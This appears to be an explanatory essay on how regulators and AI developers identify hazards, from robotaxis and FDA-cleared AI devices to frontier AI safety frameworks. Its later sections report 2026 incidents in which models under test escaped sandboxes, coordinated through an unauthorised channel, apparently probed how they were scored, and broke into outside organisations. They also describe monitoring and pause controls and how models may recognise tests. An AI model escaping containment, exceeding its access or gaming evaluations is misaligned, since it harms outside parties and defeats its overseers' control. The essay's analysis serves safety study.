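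Stopping a driverless car is often the safest choice for its passengers, but it can endanger other people. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. They criticise the car standards for concentrating on crashes, because an analyst who counts only crashes as harm has no reason to consider what happens when a stopped car delays a fire engine.

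### A good record with gaps in it

Waymo's overall crash record looks very good. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two liability claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

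Such large differences are unlikely to come only from a favourable choice of comparison, though Koopman and Widen warn that a fair human baseline is hard to find. A distance of 56.7 million miles is too short to compare deaths. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary drivers would have about 0.7 deaths over that distance, so a fleet no safer than average would have a roughly 50% chance of none.

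These figures can't reveal the school bus problem, because no car hit anyone. A car that illegally passes a bus a hundred times without a collision adds no crashes to its record. A low average crash rate can therefore hide a particular hazard, just as a detector's low average miss rate can hide that it misses people who are crouching. The average can also hide who bears the risk. Of the fire department's 74 cases, 11 were in or around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district.

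If Waymo's figures are roughly right, replacing its driverless cars with human drivers would lead to more injuries, even though the humans' mistakes would be more familiar. A new incident doesn't by itself prove that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

### Medical devices approved by resemblance

Most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The company often doesn't need a clinical trial.

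This process is mainly compliance-based, with an older product partly taking the place of a written rule. But medical device makers also use a risk management standard, ISO 14971, which the National Academies list as one of the bases for national rules.

Comparing a new device with an older one works well when the new one can fail only in the ways the old one did, but it is less convincing for machine learning. A program that marks possible tumours on scans may have the same purpose as an older program with hand-written rules, but the comparison doesn't show whether the new one has learned to rely on marks from one hospital's scanner. In 2023, Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA had cleared, and found that more than a third went back to a device without machine learning.

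In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues found that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, a total of 182 times. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation, meaning tests of how well the device works on patients or their data.

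Ordinary use revealed these problems quickly, which suggests that more realistic testing before release could have found many of them. But the study can't show that missing validation caused the recalls. More people have the chance to find a fault in a widely used device from a large company, and a careful company may recall a product that another would leave on sale. Some recalls also involve ordinary software or hardware faults rather than something the device had learned.

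Other medical software has reached hospitals without FDA clearance. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records systems, developed one such model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. This finding was first published by researchers who had checked the model on patients at their own hospital, which used it, rather than by a regulator or Epic.

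Doctors make the final decision with many medical AI tools. The National Academies point out that this differs from the usual approach to safety-critical systems, which is to show that a system is safe before use without relying on a person to catch its errors. A doctor can easily overrule a false alarm but may not notice when the tool misses a problem.

### Finding hazards in service

Companies and regulators have three main ways to find hazards that both processes missed: collecting incident reports, releasing a product in stages, and monitoring how it behaves.

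Incident reporting can find hazards that nobody predicted, as long as someone notices that something went wrong. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It opened its investigation of Cruise after two such reports involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars driving too close to people in crosswalks. As Koopman and Widen explain, the agency can act on a pattern of dangerous behaviour even if the vehicle meets every federal standard. But a crash reporting rule doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without touching anyone, and a company can leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did in its first report.

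Staged release limits the number of people hurt before somebody finds the cause. Suppose a fault injures someone once in 100,000 trips, and the company needs two weeks after the first injury to fix it. At a million trips a week, the fault would injure about 20 more people in those two weeks. At 10,000 trips a week, the expected number is 0.2, although the first person is still injured. A fault that injures someone once in ten million trips would take about 19 years to appear at the lower rate, so the company would almost certainly expand before seeing it.

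Monitoring is most useful when it catches dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. Austin's school buses had cameras to record drivers who ignored the stop arms, and these also recorded the January incident. An old traffic rule and the equipment for enforcing it therefore helped to expose a fault in driverless cars. Medical errors are harder to catch this way. If a program overlooks a tumour, the scan may be taken as normal until the patient becomes ill, and even then nobody may connect the illness with the software.

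Learning from service puts at risk people who may have nothing to gain from the product. The woman in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test. After her death, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment for public road tests, and that NHTSA evaluate it. The National Academies go further and want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used. They also suggest independent review of the plans, like the ethical review of medical research on people. They note that the FAA usually gets involved early in a design, while NHTSA more often gets involved near the end.

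Service data also can't show how many hazards a company prevented. Suppose one company's design had 100 hazards and its engineers removed 90, while another's had 20 and its engineers removed 10. Both products go on sale with 10 hazards. Even if all of these are later discovered, the two service records will look the same, although the first team removed 90 per cent of its hazards and the second only half. To compare the teams, researchers would need the hazard logs and design changes from before release, which companies rarely publish.

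## Frontier AI: lists of known dangers and the incidents of 2026

Companies rarely publish their hazard logs, but developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that list the dangers the developers test for. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

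### From a risk assessment to a fixed test

A typical framework has a short list of feared capabilities, a threshold for each, tests to show whether a model has reached it, and safeguards the company must have in place if it has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

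OpenAI chose the list through a risk assessment. A capability has to meet five criteria:

- Somebody can describe a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Testers can measure it.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could cause that harm in the same way with the tools of 2021.
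- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

After that, the work looks much more like compliance. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the scores that would indicate High or Critical capability. If the model scores lower, an internal group of OpenAI leaders may conclude that it has neither and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for deeper tests and use its own judgement. But tests of a model's knowledge of biology are unlikely to reveal a danger unrelated to biology.

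The requirement that testers can measure a capability is a particular problem for novel hazards. The requirement makes sense because a threshold is useless without a measurement, but it keeps dangers that nobody knows how to measure off the main list, however severe they are. OpenAI has a separate list of dangers to study further, such as models that undermine their own safeguards or deliberately do badly in tests.

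Companies also disagree about what belongs on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework a few months later. Its researchers look for ways a model could cause severe harm, then set the threshold at the minimum capability the model would need.

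Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic relies less on fixed tests than OpenAI does, because it thinks nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is under control, which is closer to goal-based regulation. But it doesn't promise to follow all its recommendations if its competitors don't.

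### Looking for dangers that aren't on the list

In its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI promised to search continually for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk". In the 2025 version, OpenAI describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research, outside experts and the US government, and says it reviews its list of dangers periodically or when it learns something significant. The 2025 version does not give the steps for finding a new danger, so it is hard to tell how thorough the search is.

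Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain how it decided which threats to assess. Readers can then point out a missing threat, but only if someone thinks of it. Google DeepMind has said its assessments include systematic risk identification.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out a search in more detail. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter names four risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer also has to look for others:

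1. List the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using research, incident records and experience with similar models.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk.
3. Decide which of them are systemic, and add these to the four named risks.
4. Write scenarios that describe how each risk could lead to harm.
5. Test the model, partly with open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
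6. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, and keep watching for problems after release.

This combines a fixed list with a hazard analysis, as UL 4600 does for driverless cars. The weak point is the list in step 1, because when a developer finds no additional risks, the list doesn't show how carefully it searched.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the code and a Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so the governance framework builds on the list OpenAI already had.

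### Borrowing methods from older industries

In 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries and suggested how AI companies could use them. The techniques included STPA and bow-tie analysis, in which a team writes an unwanted event in the middle of a page, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then marks the barriers on each path. They thought that these techniques would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, but that companies should at least try the obvious ones.

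Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, had already led a hazard analysis of OpenAI's programming model Codex, published in 2022. A year later she proposed giving AI systems an operational design domain, as carmakers do for driverless cars. This would help analysts, who can't say much about the hazards of a system that anybody may use for anything. But it is hard to do for general-purpose models, which developers sell because customers can find new uses for them.

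*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety cases could help both companies and governments, and discusses what still has to happen before they can inform important decisions. Koessler and Schuett are among the co-authors, so this paper and their other work aren't independent endorsements of older methods.

Safety researchers outside the AI companies are more critical. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate nascent and set out to rethink its foundations. As York researchers, they aren't hostile to the method itself.

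Anthropic's alignment researchers have published sketches of a safety case but stress that a full one would need far more measurement and could run to hundreds of pages. They think a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably impossible, and would ideally like an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

Such a limit is hard to establish by testing, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose a model completes 30,000 test tasks without a dangerous action. By the rule of 3/n, this supports a rate below

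3/30,000 = 1/10,000

per task with 95 per cent confidence. But if the model recognises nine in ten of the tasks as tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 are informative, and the limit rises to one in 1,000. The developer may not know which 3,000 they are.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past these controls, compromised parts of the company's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly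 to find out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they had already been cancelled. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) published its first account five days later.

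OpenAI could have found the problem sooner. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident.

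Those safeguards were missing because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two groups' report is therefore a useful outside check on the attack, but not on how OpenAI handled the warning signs in the weeks before it.

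### Had anyone named the hazard?

OpenAI had partly identified the hazard. In the cybersecurity section of its 2025 framework, it warned that a model able to get around monitoring or sandboxing (the isolation of a program from other systems) could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks. For a High model, it required safeguards against misaligned behaviour (behaviour people didn't intend) before "large-scale internal deployment", but didn't clearly require them for a test.

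The framework's instructions for testing also made this hazard worse. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and to give it the best available tools. Otherwise the test would underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model. But testers then remove one layer of protection while they ask the model to practise attacks. OpenAI's list was mostly about what a model might do once people were using it, whereas in this case the test itself was dangerous. Safety tests have been dangerous in other industries too. For example, the Chernobyl reactor exploded during one in 1986.

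The definition of severe harm probably also drew attention away from the problem. A break-in at one company falls far short of thousands of deaths, so it would not have been put on the list by itself, but it was an early sign that a model could escape control.

STPA could have represented the hazard. An analyst would have treated the testing staff as a controller and "start the test" as a command, then asked when that command is unsafe. One answer is "when the model can reach somebody else's computers". For the command "stop the test", the analyst would have had to ask how the staff would know to give it. But this analysis is easy in hindsight, as it was for the rental cars on the ferries.

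Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and its threshold for sabotage covered acts that would substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe, so the policy would not have led testers to this hazard. Because this kind of problem occurred at two companies within a few months, it is unlikely to have been a freak accident.

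OpenAI's process worked better for a danger on the list. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on 1 September. The rating brought stricter safeguards, and many of Astra's training runs and tests had to wait until they met the new security requirements. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

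Astra was the first model rated Critical, a threshold for models that are very capable at hacking. The less capable models that had already broken into Hugging Face did not have that rating.

### What changed, and what happened next

In August, OpenAI paused some training and strengthened the isolation of its research systems. It also extended its monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) in which its stronger models use tools. It estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. An agent might therefore continue for an hour after the system first detected the problem.

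On 20 September, a model in training got limited access to the internet despite the new controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The hazard was no longer new, since everyone at the company already knew that a model might escape, but they had missed another of its causes. Naming a hazard gives engineers a reason to search for its causes, but they may not find them all.

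OpenAI similarly concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it should not rely on isolation alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment so that staff can find gaps first. A new control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or an automatic rule still has to give the order.

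Like the steel enclosure around the 787's battery, these protections can help even against causes nobody has predicted. But testing the barriers with OpenAI's current models may miss routes that a later, more capable model could find.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. Its paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complications that are hard to foresee. The proposal is more modest than the title suggests, but it does not present the documentation as a full safety case.

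The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed contents. Developers should stop rewarding models for cheating, check whether models recognise tests, keep records that agents can't alter, and pause a run automatically when a serious alert occurs. Many of these are fixed requirements, so the safety case would contain something like a checklist. The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not the model's later use. The July break-in happened during evaluations, so the guidelines might not have covered it. OpenAI's November policy is broader and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

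According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and each could veto the training run. Managers responsible for a run would also be judged on the safety case and any incident in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to take the work seriously, but also a reason to hope that nobody reports an incident.

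The reviewers in this scheme all work for the developer, so Leveson's worry about confirmation bias and Hopkins's about a lack of outside scrutiny both apply. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi doubted the proposal would be enough but thought implementing it fully would be a great improvement. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

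### Outside reviews and the law

Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every Risk Report on time without judging whether the reports missed a danger. Anthropic also wants outside experts to examine the reasoning in its Risk Reports, which would be a better way to find hazards the reports missed. This examination is required only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information.

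California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain in it how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire an auditor. They must also address catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including models that get around oversight. Californian lawmakers had named a hazard close to the one at Hugging Face before that incident. But they defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, so a developer could meet this requirement without considering smaller break-ins.

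In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules based on capabilities and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules would be easier to enforce than a company's own promises. But if lawmakers copied the current lists of known dangers, they would also copy the gaps, and a company can change its framework much faster than Congress can change a law.

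### A threshold without a named danger

OpenAI's latest proposal, from 30 November, would require safeguards even if nobody had named a particular danger. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants the industry to agree on levels of general capability and show that it has adequate safeguards before crossing each one. At the first level, the question would be whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

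One of the proposed measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity doesn't show whether the model has become better at chemistry or hacking. This is part of its appeal as a trigger, because the developer would have to stop and provide evidence without first predicting what might go wrong. The NRC's proposal for microreactors has a similar advantage.

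But perplexity is a poor common measure of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values from different companies are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the perplexity threshold, so OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, and the company has not specified who would enforce the limits.
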